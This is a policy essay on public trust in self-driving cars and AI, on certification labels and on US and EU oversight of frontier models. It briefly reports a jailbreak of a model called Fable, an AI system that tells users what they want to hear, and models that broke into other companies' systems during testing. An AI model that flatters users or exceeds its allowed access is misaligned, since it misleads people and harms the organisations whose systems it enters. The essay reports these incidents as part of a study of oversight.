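By 2025 there was far more evidence, and Waymo's record on injuries was good. Yet the share of respondents who were afraid was within two percentage points of its level just before the Tempe crash. Only 13% said they would trust the vehicle, up from 9% the year before, and another 26% were unsure. The comparison with the period before Tempe is rough, because the early surveys may have given people less room to say they were unsure.

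The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a related survey of better-informed people. About 2,000 people a year watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis kept only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. Their trust in fully self-driving vehicles still fell over the period, as did their comfort with driverless taxis. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely worried about malfunctions in a vehicle that could drive itself anywhere. No such vehicle is on sale, and Waymo's cars work only in certain areas, so this result doesn't show that respondents were mistaken about Waymo.

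Comfort with driverless trains and subways rose over the same years, so respondents weren't simply afraid of machines. Trust in "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road, also rose, and this trend is more worrying. People seem to feel safest with a human in charge, but that arrangement depends on the human paying attention. Level 2 systems may well prevent crashes when people use them properly, but the Foundation notes that some drivers do other things while the car steers, and the operator in Tempe had been watching television.

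The Foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred the most automated car, 57% later chose something less automated, while 49% of those who first preferred the least automated car later chose something more automated. The 57% figure is not clear evidence of disillusion, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down.

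Most people still judge self-driving cars without having ridden in one. In a national survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala (2026) found that roughly one in fourteen had done so. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, the *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used driverless taxis and that most were sceptical of their safety. As with the MAX, though, opinion and behaviour can differ. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company had worsened during the year, while more of them were considering using it.

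### From cars to other AI

The surveys above covered driverless cars, which are only one use of AI. They included no questions about AI developers, government oversight of them or independent testing of their models, so the 61% doesn't measure public opinion on any of these. Someone who is afraid to ride in a robotaxi may be happy to ask a chatbot for legal advice, and may have no view on whether the chatbot's developer should let outsiders test its models.

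Of these surveys, a Texas poll from June 2026 comes closest to covering oversight. Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*. This suggests that people can like a technology and still want somebody to check it, but it isn't evidence that a certificate would change their minds about riding in a self-driving vehicle. Respondents give up nothing by asking for stronger standards, and most people would probably ask for them in nearly any industry. It was similarly easy for 44% of United's critics to say they would pay 30% more to fly with another airline.

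Any poll on AI testing will have the same problem. If most people said they would trust a model more after independent tests, we would need to know what they thought the tests involved. Many Americans misunderstand FDA approval, and there is no reason to expect them to understand AI evaluations better. It would help to ask them what they think the tests cover, and to ask separately about the developer, the tester and the government, since the aviation polls show that people can distinguish pilots from regulators. Pollsters should also ask before the next serious accident, so that there is a baseline for later comparison.

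## AI labels: what they certify and how people respond to them

Under the best-known schemes, AI products often receive certificates without being tested by an outsider. The assessor may have read documents or interviewed managers without ever running the system, and under European law the product's maker is often the assessor. Someone who sees the certificate may well assume that an outsider tested the product.

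### The CE mark

Manufacturers put the CE mark on toys, kettles and medical devices sold in the European Union to declare that the products meet EU law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the mark to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device.

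Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product. It checks that its quality management and technical file meet the Act's requirements, and that it built the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. A maker of systems that identify people by their faces can do the same if it has followed the relevant standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment the device already needs.

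In the ISO and IEC vocabulary, the mark on the hiring software is therefore a declaration, not a certificate. It is based on paperwork and how the company is organised. The file has to include test results, but the maker runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. A notified body has more power to examine how the system behaves. It can demand further tests, run its own if the maker's don't satisfy it, and, as a last resort, get access to the model.

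The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. A maker who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. As adopted, the Act applied its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. But the standards are late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so that makers would have the standards first. On either timetable, the mark is too new for anyone to have compared the harm done by AI systems with and without it, the way researchers have for cars with good and poor crash ratings.

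### A certificate for the company and a grade for the chatbot

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants the certificate has to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, assign responsibilities, and audit itself regularly. An outside certifier then checks that it does these things. The standard sets no minimum for how well a system must perform.

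The security blog SimeonOnSecurity compares ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO/IEC 27001, the older certificate for information security, and points out that companies certified under the older standard still get breached. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee security, but it may still be informative, since breaches might be rarer among certified companies. The old workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 also examined only procedures, and certified workplaces had fewer injuries. Nobody knows yet whether ISO/IEC 42001 will prove as informative as OHSAS 18001 or will turn out like a website seal.

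AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does test behaviour. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons, uses other AI models to judge the answers, and gives a grade from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades are relative. A chatbot is "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, so if the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that fails on 3% is still "good". A shopper who read the grade as absolute would make the mistake Fromer described with the mark for light products. The test also covers only what a chatbot writes in reply to a prompt, so it doesn't show whether the same model is safe when it books flights or runs code.

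None of these schemes tests how well a person does with the system's help. Experts in a 2026 interview study wanted certificates for medical AI to cover the doctor and the system as a team, according to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. The cases of the 737 MAX pilots and the operator in Tempe are good reasons to do so. The AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but a maker can describe a sensible plan for oversight in its documentation without checking whether the overseer pays attention.

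### Acceptable to whom?

The EU says it wants AI to be "trustworthy". In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act requires makers to reduce a high-risk system's risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Once a system meets this and the Act's other requirements, its maker can sell it, and the EU expects the public to trust it.

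Laux and colleagues think this expectation is naive. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in AI used by public bodies, and concluded that trust depends on much more than the level of risk, including what people think of the institution using the system. It is therefore uncertain whether the EU can engineer trust by law, and the public might distrust trustworthy systems or trust untrustworthy ones.

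The best defence of the Act is that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a law can't base that decision on how people feel. A rule requiring systems to be trusted would reward good marketing. O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness supports the Act here, because it makes sense to define trustworthiness without mentioning public trust. Aviation and drug regulators also mean "acceptable risk" when they say "safe".

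I can't refute this reply as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't answer who judges whether a risk is acceptable. For drugs, the FDA decides, and it doesn't sell them. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants. Under the AI Act, the company that profits from the software is the first to judge that risk, although it falls on the applicants, and usually no outsider reviews the judgement before sale. Anyone who then calls the software trustworthy is asking those applicants to rely on a judgement they had no part in and can't inspect.

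### Whether a label raises trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran the best-known experiment in favour of labels. They used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss scheme with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. After 12 interviews, they surveyed 302 people, representative of Switzerland by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same systems again, this time as labelled systems.

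With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes ones. These effects are small to medium. On average, people still trusted a labelled system for a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one for a low-stakes use.

The design probably exaggerates the effect, because no control group rated the systems twice without a label in between, and respondents could easily guess the purpose of the second round of questions. The interviews suggest that people didn't fully understand the label. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees understood "fair user interaction" as the scheme intends it. One wanted the label to include a criterion for how often the AI is right, and some worried that a label without one could lead to "blind trust".

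Later experiments have given mixed results. In 2024 Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues reported a preregistered study (one whose plan is published in advance) in which seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal, but they may simply be more trusting in general. Participants most wanted seals for mathematically verified systems, although they understood those seals the least. *Explained or Certified?*, a study of 436 people, also found that a seal made no difference to trust, according to OwnYourAI's summary.

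Two 2026 papers again found that labels raise trust. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, a label increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it, and did so more when it listed the principles behind it. The label also lowered trust in systems without one, a reaction that Lizzeri's fee-seeking certifier depends on. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect* tested 644 people with an AI system for spotting bacterial infestation. Before using it, those who saw a certificate rated their trust at 3.53 on average, against 3.19 for the rest, and reported being less vigilant.

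A label can raise trust but often doesn't, and nobody has convincingly explained why. Who issues it seems to matter. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people, nearly all with practical experience of AI, who looked at prototype labels that graded AI models on accuracy and energy use, much like the labels on washing machines. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees disagreed about whether makers should be allowed to certify themselves.

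### Words on the label

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested the EU's preferred term, "trustworthy". They gave 478 people a text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, followed by three stories about systems that help drivers plan, park and steer. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident driving with it.

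The choice of word did make a difference to two of the eight questions about the technology in general. People who read "trustworthy" rated the systems as easier to use and more benevolent. The second finding would be worrying if it held up, because a parking system has no goodwill. But Dorsch and Deroy tested 13 outcomes. If the word had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least two would come out significant about 14% of the time. The study also had no control group that read neither word, so it can't show whether either one raises trust.

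### Stated trust and behaviour

Most of these studies asked people how they felt. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, also asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would hand to a financial adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no stated checks. A second group got an AI with a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation known for inspecting cars. A third got an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a certified human.

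| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers. Tausch and colleagues still see a hint that the proof affected behaviour, because the median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof. The hint is weak because people favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. Based on the averages and the spread of the answers, the true effect of the proof could be anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more.

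The participants may also have been right not to react. They read that the TÜV certificate covered processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The proof did cover correct functioning, but an adviser that always respects its client's appetite for risk can still lose money. The inheritance was also imaginary, so they had little reason to think hard about any of this.

The adviser's results did change people's trust. Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Participants rated the successful adviser 4.9 out of 7 for dependability and the unsuccessful one 3.4, although they had read that the market was partly responsible for the results.

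A label can also lower people's stated trust in an AI system with little effect on their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Among 2,610 people, those who saw a warning about this tendency or its effects said they trusted the system slightly less and were less likely to return to it. The warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

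### The trust tipping point

To explain why seals sometimes fail, Wischnewski and colleagues drew on the idea of a trust tipping point, which Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020 for website seals. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label raises trust in a system that people don't yet trust much, but adds nothing above a certain level of trust. As Fischer and colleagues describe it, labels work best on moderately trusted systems and less well on systems that people trust very little or very much.

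Bayes' rule alone predicts the hump, with the largest shifts among people who start out unsure. A label with a diagnostic value of 2 doubles the odds that a system is safe. Someone who was 50% confident should become 67% confident, a rise of 17 points. Someone who started at 90% should rise to about 95%, and someone who started at 5% to about 10%. A label may therefore be working as it should even if it hardly moves people who were already confident either way.

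The Swiss survey fits both versions, since the label had more effect for the high-stakes uses, where trust started near the middle of the scale. But the tipping point doesn't easily explain the robo-advisor result, because trust in the unchecked adviser was also close to the middle, where a label should have had plenty of room to raise it. Unless researchers say in advance where the tipping point lies, they can use it to explain almost any failure.

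### Scepticism towards seals

A seal can also reduce trust. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, cite a survey in which some consumers trusted a website less when it displayed one. They attribute this to people recognising the seal as an attempt to persuade them and wondering why the company is trying so hard. Edelman's findings about sites with the TRUSTe seal suggest that this suspicion is reasonable.

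Lins and colleagues tested the idea on 757 Americans, using an invented cloud storage service with an invented seal. Four groups saw the service's website and then read a magazine article about the seal. The article described the seal as either reliable or unreliable, and its issuer as either credible or not. (A fifth group read no article.)

People who read that the seal and its issuer were both good doubted them less than each of the other three groups did, so bad news about either one was enough to increase doubt. If the issuer wasn't credible, people rated the seal as equally unreliable whatever the article said about the seal. This is sensible, because a careless certifier's seal is worth little even if its written standard is excellent.

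People who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust the storage company and suspect it of trying to manipulate them. This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from a statistical model of people's answers to different questions, not from a direct comparison of the groups. But it suggests that an honest company can lose people's trust if the certifier whose seal it bought later disgraces itself.

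### Whether trust follows rigour

A label guides people well only if it raises their trust more when the certification behind it is rigorous than when it is lax. Few of these experiments could have detected that difference, because most of them compared a label with no label. If trust rises by 9 points when people see a label, that doesn't show whether it would rise less for a label based only on paperwork than for one based on a year of tests.

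The study by Lins and colleagues comes closest to showing that people trust better certifications more. Participants believed in a seal more when it was described as better. But the study concerned cloud storage, and everyone saw the same seal. Their beliefs changed because of an article about it, and most buyers never read one. The robo-advisor study suggests that more rigorous certification doesn't earn more trust. Participants trusted a mathematical proof no more than a process certificate, although the proof is far more rigorous. However, the two also covered different things, and few participants can have known what such a proof involves.

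*Certified But Imperfect* varied the AI system's reliability but kept the certificate the same. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most to their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one. OwnYourAI also reports that the certificate helped people rely on the unreliable system appropriately, because they followed its correct advice more often. But appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and someone who accepted all advice would still follow all the correct advice.

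People can make good use of honest information about quality. In the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who weren't told how poor their AI adviser was did worse than they would have alone. Once they knew, their performance recovered. However, they learned the adviser's actual quality, which is much easier to use than a seal whose meaning depends on how strict the certifier was.

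### An experiment on calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how safe or reliable a system is. To test whether labels produce calibrated trust, researchers would need certifiers that differ in rigour, systems that differ in quality, and participants with something to lose.

Participants could do a task with right answers, such as spotting infected samples, and earn money for each one they got right. Each would get advice from an AI system drawn from a large pool, half of them good and half poor. Two certifiers would have tested the whole pool. As in the example at the start, the strict one would pass 95% of good systems and 10% of poor ones, and the lenient one 95% and 50%. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that each result justifies:

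| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| System passed | 90% | 66% |
| System failed | 5% | 9% |

The researchers would randomly assign people to one of two certifiers, whose seals would look alike except for the name. Some people would see only the seal, some would also read a plain description of the tests, and some would see the pass rates. Another group would see no seals and should be 50% confident.

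Before using their system, each participant would estimate the chance that it was good. Asking about accuracy as well as trust would lose little, since people's trust in an AI system's predictions and their estimates of its accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). Unlike trust, an estimate of accuracy can be compared with the truth. The researchers would also count how often participants accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

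The main result would be how much more confident people were in a system passed by the strict certifier than in one passed by the other. A gap of about 24 points would mean their trust was calibrated, and no gap would mean the seal was purely a trust signal. If the gap appeared only among people who saw the pass rates, that would be a strong argument for making certifiers publish them. A gap among people who read the description would mean that ordinary people can recognise a serious test. People who saw only the seal couldn't know the difference at first, but repeated rounds would show whether they learned it from experience, and how much bad advice they received before they did.

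The researchers should also vary the issuer independently of the tests, so that a respected issuer, such as a government agency, sometimes backs the lenient tests. If people trusted a label because of its issuer, regardless of the tests, a respected body could do real harm by backing a weak scheme.

Such an experiment would be affordable. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points, as they did for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey, roughly 400 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap, which is a quarter of the gap that full calibration requires.

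## Who approves frontier AI models, and on what grounds

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, have no seal that such an experiment could test. No US law requires a company to get permission before releasing one. But in the summer of 2026, the federal government forced two of them off the market for 19 days and slowed the release of a third. In December, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

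### The June executive order

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements that let it evaluate companies' models before and after release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. On 2 June President Trump gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. His executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". If a model scores high enough, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

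Taking part is voluntary, and nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so under the order alone, a model that was far better than older ones at helping someone make a pathogen but no better at hacking wouldn't qualify for review. The order's stated aims are national security, innovation and fast deployment, not public confidence.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but points out that it creates a government-managed review before release. Events that month suggested that the government could be quite forceful without requiring a licence.

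### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Anthropic decided to widen access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before officials had designed the review. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said the controls were so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days. Fable came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and sent more requests to weaker models.

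OpenAI restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6 for two weeks, reportedly at the White House's request. Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, apparently without any delay.

The government may have had good reason to act against Anthropic. Another private organisation had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and a regulator should reconsider when it gets such evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did much the same when it barred Waymo from freeways, but it publicly named the hazard and said what Waymo had to fix. In Fable's case, the Cato Institute says, the government relied on verbal evidence with no expert report, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

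Anthropic also says that officials had tested the model earlier and assured the company that it was safe. If so, either at least one of the two judgements was wrong or the tests couldn't find that kind of jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether the new guardrails made Fable much safer or just less useful.

### A framework that the public can't read

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials showed the voluntary framework to a group of companies on 4 August and said they didn't plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. De Mooy adds that the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its own assessments.

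Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment, and even the developer's staff have limited access to it.

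The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw such a model after release, so checking it beforehand matters more than it does for a model its developer can switch off. A voluntary American review could hardly have bound Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models most worry Washington, but American developers of such models could have been invited to take part.

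A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. In July, models that OpenAI was still testing, at least one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limiting staff access during a 30-day review would not reduce such dangers in the months before the review.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them without making it safer, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Public thresholds would at least let a developer predict whether its model would face review.

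Secrecy also makes a strict review less informative to outsiders. Suppose that half of all new models are safe enough to release, and that an outsider thinks the government is equally likely to be as strict as the strict certifier in the first section or as lenient as the lenient one. The outsider should then be 76% confident that a model that passes is safe enough to release. If the outsider knew the review was strict, a pass would justify 90% confidence.

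This would matter more if companies began to advertise the review. De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say that a model had completed the review. Nolan reports that some smaller developers already fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models to open ones. Customers who chose a model for that reason would be relying on approval without evidence of how well it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

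### The September accord and its deadlines

The order lets the government examine models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for private auditors to examine how the companies control their models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

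*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

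The accord has no legal force, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn it into law. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

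Public confidence was clearly one of the aims. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the White House that people needed to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That is a good aim if the audits can also produce findings that lower public confidence.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up the accord in the autumn. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter in October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it told companies to report incidents. On 3 December the White House published the dates it had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By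 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The companies have therefore promised to hire auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring auditors early could be useful if they help find gaps before the standards are final, though an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to criticise it.

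Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, makes a broader complaint in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would benefit from these because it sells accredited AI assessments, but the gap she describes is real. A firm could examine a few controls, leave out the most serious risks and issue a favourable report, and customers might take it as a verdict on the whole system.

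Even a thorough audit under the accord would mostly examine the company's controls. It would be more like certifying a workplace safety management system than crash-testing a car. A company could pass with modest controls that worked as designed.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report before they deploy each new model. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, which does not mention any power for the auditor to stop a release. The article was published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the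 bill's wording.

California started by regulating auditors, through two 2026 laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for the organisations that verify AI companies' safety practices. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

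A register can exclude people with no relevant expertise, but it doesn't give those on it a reason to report bad news. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too, and many still reported false readings.

Several bills before Congress would put outside assessment into federal law:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which has sponsors from both parties, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI supports it. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants oversight to sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".
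- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act** would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. It identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy warns that better algorithms can give a model the same abilities with less computation, and that cheap further training can add new ones without crossing the line.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident.

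### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the high-risk products that carry the CE mark. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer of such a model doesn't need approval before releasing it, but must notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

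A code of practice from July 2025 adds outside evaluation for companies that sign its safety chapter. The company picks the evaluator, and it can go without one if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find anyone qualified. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

The Commission's powers are stronger after release. As adopted, the Act let it enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require the developer to restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not their safety tests. Public acceptance is one of the Act's aims, since its stated purposes include the uptake of "trustworthy" AI.

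### Assessors inside the companies

Some proposals would put outside assessors inside AI companies, much as government examiners work inside large banks. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require something similar.

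Such access would address the failure that did the most damage at Boeing, where an alarming test result never reached the regulator. An outsider who can read internal messages and question engineers is much more likely to learn of such a result than one who sees only a finished report. However, Boeing's delegated staff also had plenty of access and still didn't tell the FAA, because they lacked the independence or the nerve.

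The table compares four arrangements already in force or agreed.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the assessor | Access | Standard | Power to stop a release | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | The government does both | Nearly finished model for up to 30 days | Classified | None under the order, but the government has used export controls | Nothing required |
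| September accord | The company does both | Undefined | The company's own controls | None | Nothing required |
| Illinois law | The company hires the auditor | Under the Act's rules | The Act and the company's safety plan | None reported | Audit results, under the Act's rules |
| EU AI Act | The company, or the Commission for its own checks | The Commission can demand access | The Act and the code of practice | None in advance, but the Commission can order a recall | A summary of training data |

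In most rows the company chooses its assessor, and no private assessor listed is known to have the power to stop a release. The government can stop one in practice, but it publishes the least.

### Licences, supervised auditors and voluntary checks

The argument for a licence starts with the people who bear the risk. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, neither the hospital nor its patients agreed to that risk, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer. A licensing agency can refuse an application or ask for another test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as compulsory repairs. The government also knows things that private assessors don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified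 intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the abilities that no private company can match.

A licence could also protect developers better than informal pressure does. De Mooy proposes written reasons for every decision, an appeal to another authority, and a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The main drawback of a licence is delay, which can outweigh the benefit in Henry and Ottaviani's model when most products are good. De Mooy's time limit would cap the delay, but it would also let a model through whenever the agency ran out of time.

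Supporters of private auditors doubt that any agency could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. FINRA writes rules for brokers and can expel those who break them. By September leaders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. If it worked like FINRA, the companies would still pay, but no company could pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one. Its independence would depend on how closely the government supervised it, because otherwise the companies would set the pass mark for their own products.

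The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation will also keep auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But Andersen had an excellent reputation and still approved the accounts. Its collapse may have frightened other auditors, but it came too late to protect Enron's investors.

Supervision would help make assessors competent as well as honest. Even a fully independent assessor can be dangerous if it doesn't know how to contain the model it is testing. In one of the summer's incidents, an outside testing company, Irregular, misconfigured an evaluation and gave a Meta model access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems.

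The case for voluntary assessment is that it can start at once and change quickly. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Congress has passed nothing. A law written in 2026 might also keep requiring tests that are useless by 2028. A White House official told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that the companies understood what the framework required and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was dire. Companies may also be franker with assessors when they volunteer than when a law compels them.

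A company that volunteers for assessment can stop, and competition discourages it from slowing down alone. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were good but depended only on their goodwill. NHTSA's abandoned voluntary programme for driverless cars also suggests that voluntary schemes may not last. Not all AI companies want assessment to stay voluntary, as OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act shows.

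Whichever approach is adopted, some steps have to come before others. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because it reads like a list of obligations but depends on "unstated prerequisites". For instance, audits need a standard, and companies' reports are comparable only if they measure the same things.

### Approval without published criteria

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval, which it thinks would invite political favouritism and let big companies capture the regulator, but it considers the White House's informal system worse in some respects. The FDA works under a statute, gives technical reasons tied to particular risks and answers to Congress. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, nobody outside the process knew what had made Fable too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

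This criticism is persuasive whether or not Fable was dangerous. A government that gives no criteria can't show that it would have treated another company the same way, and even a correct decision then gives little reason to trust the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants much more regulation than the Cato Institute does and campaigns for enforceable federal rules, has reached a similar view. It said of the framework that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

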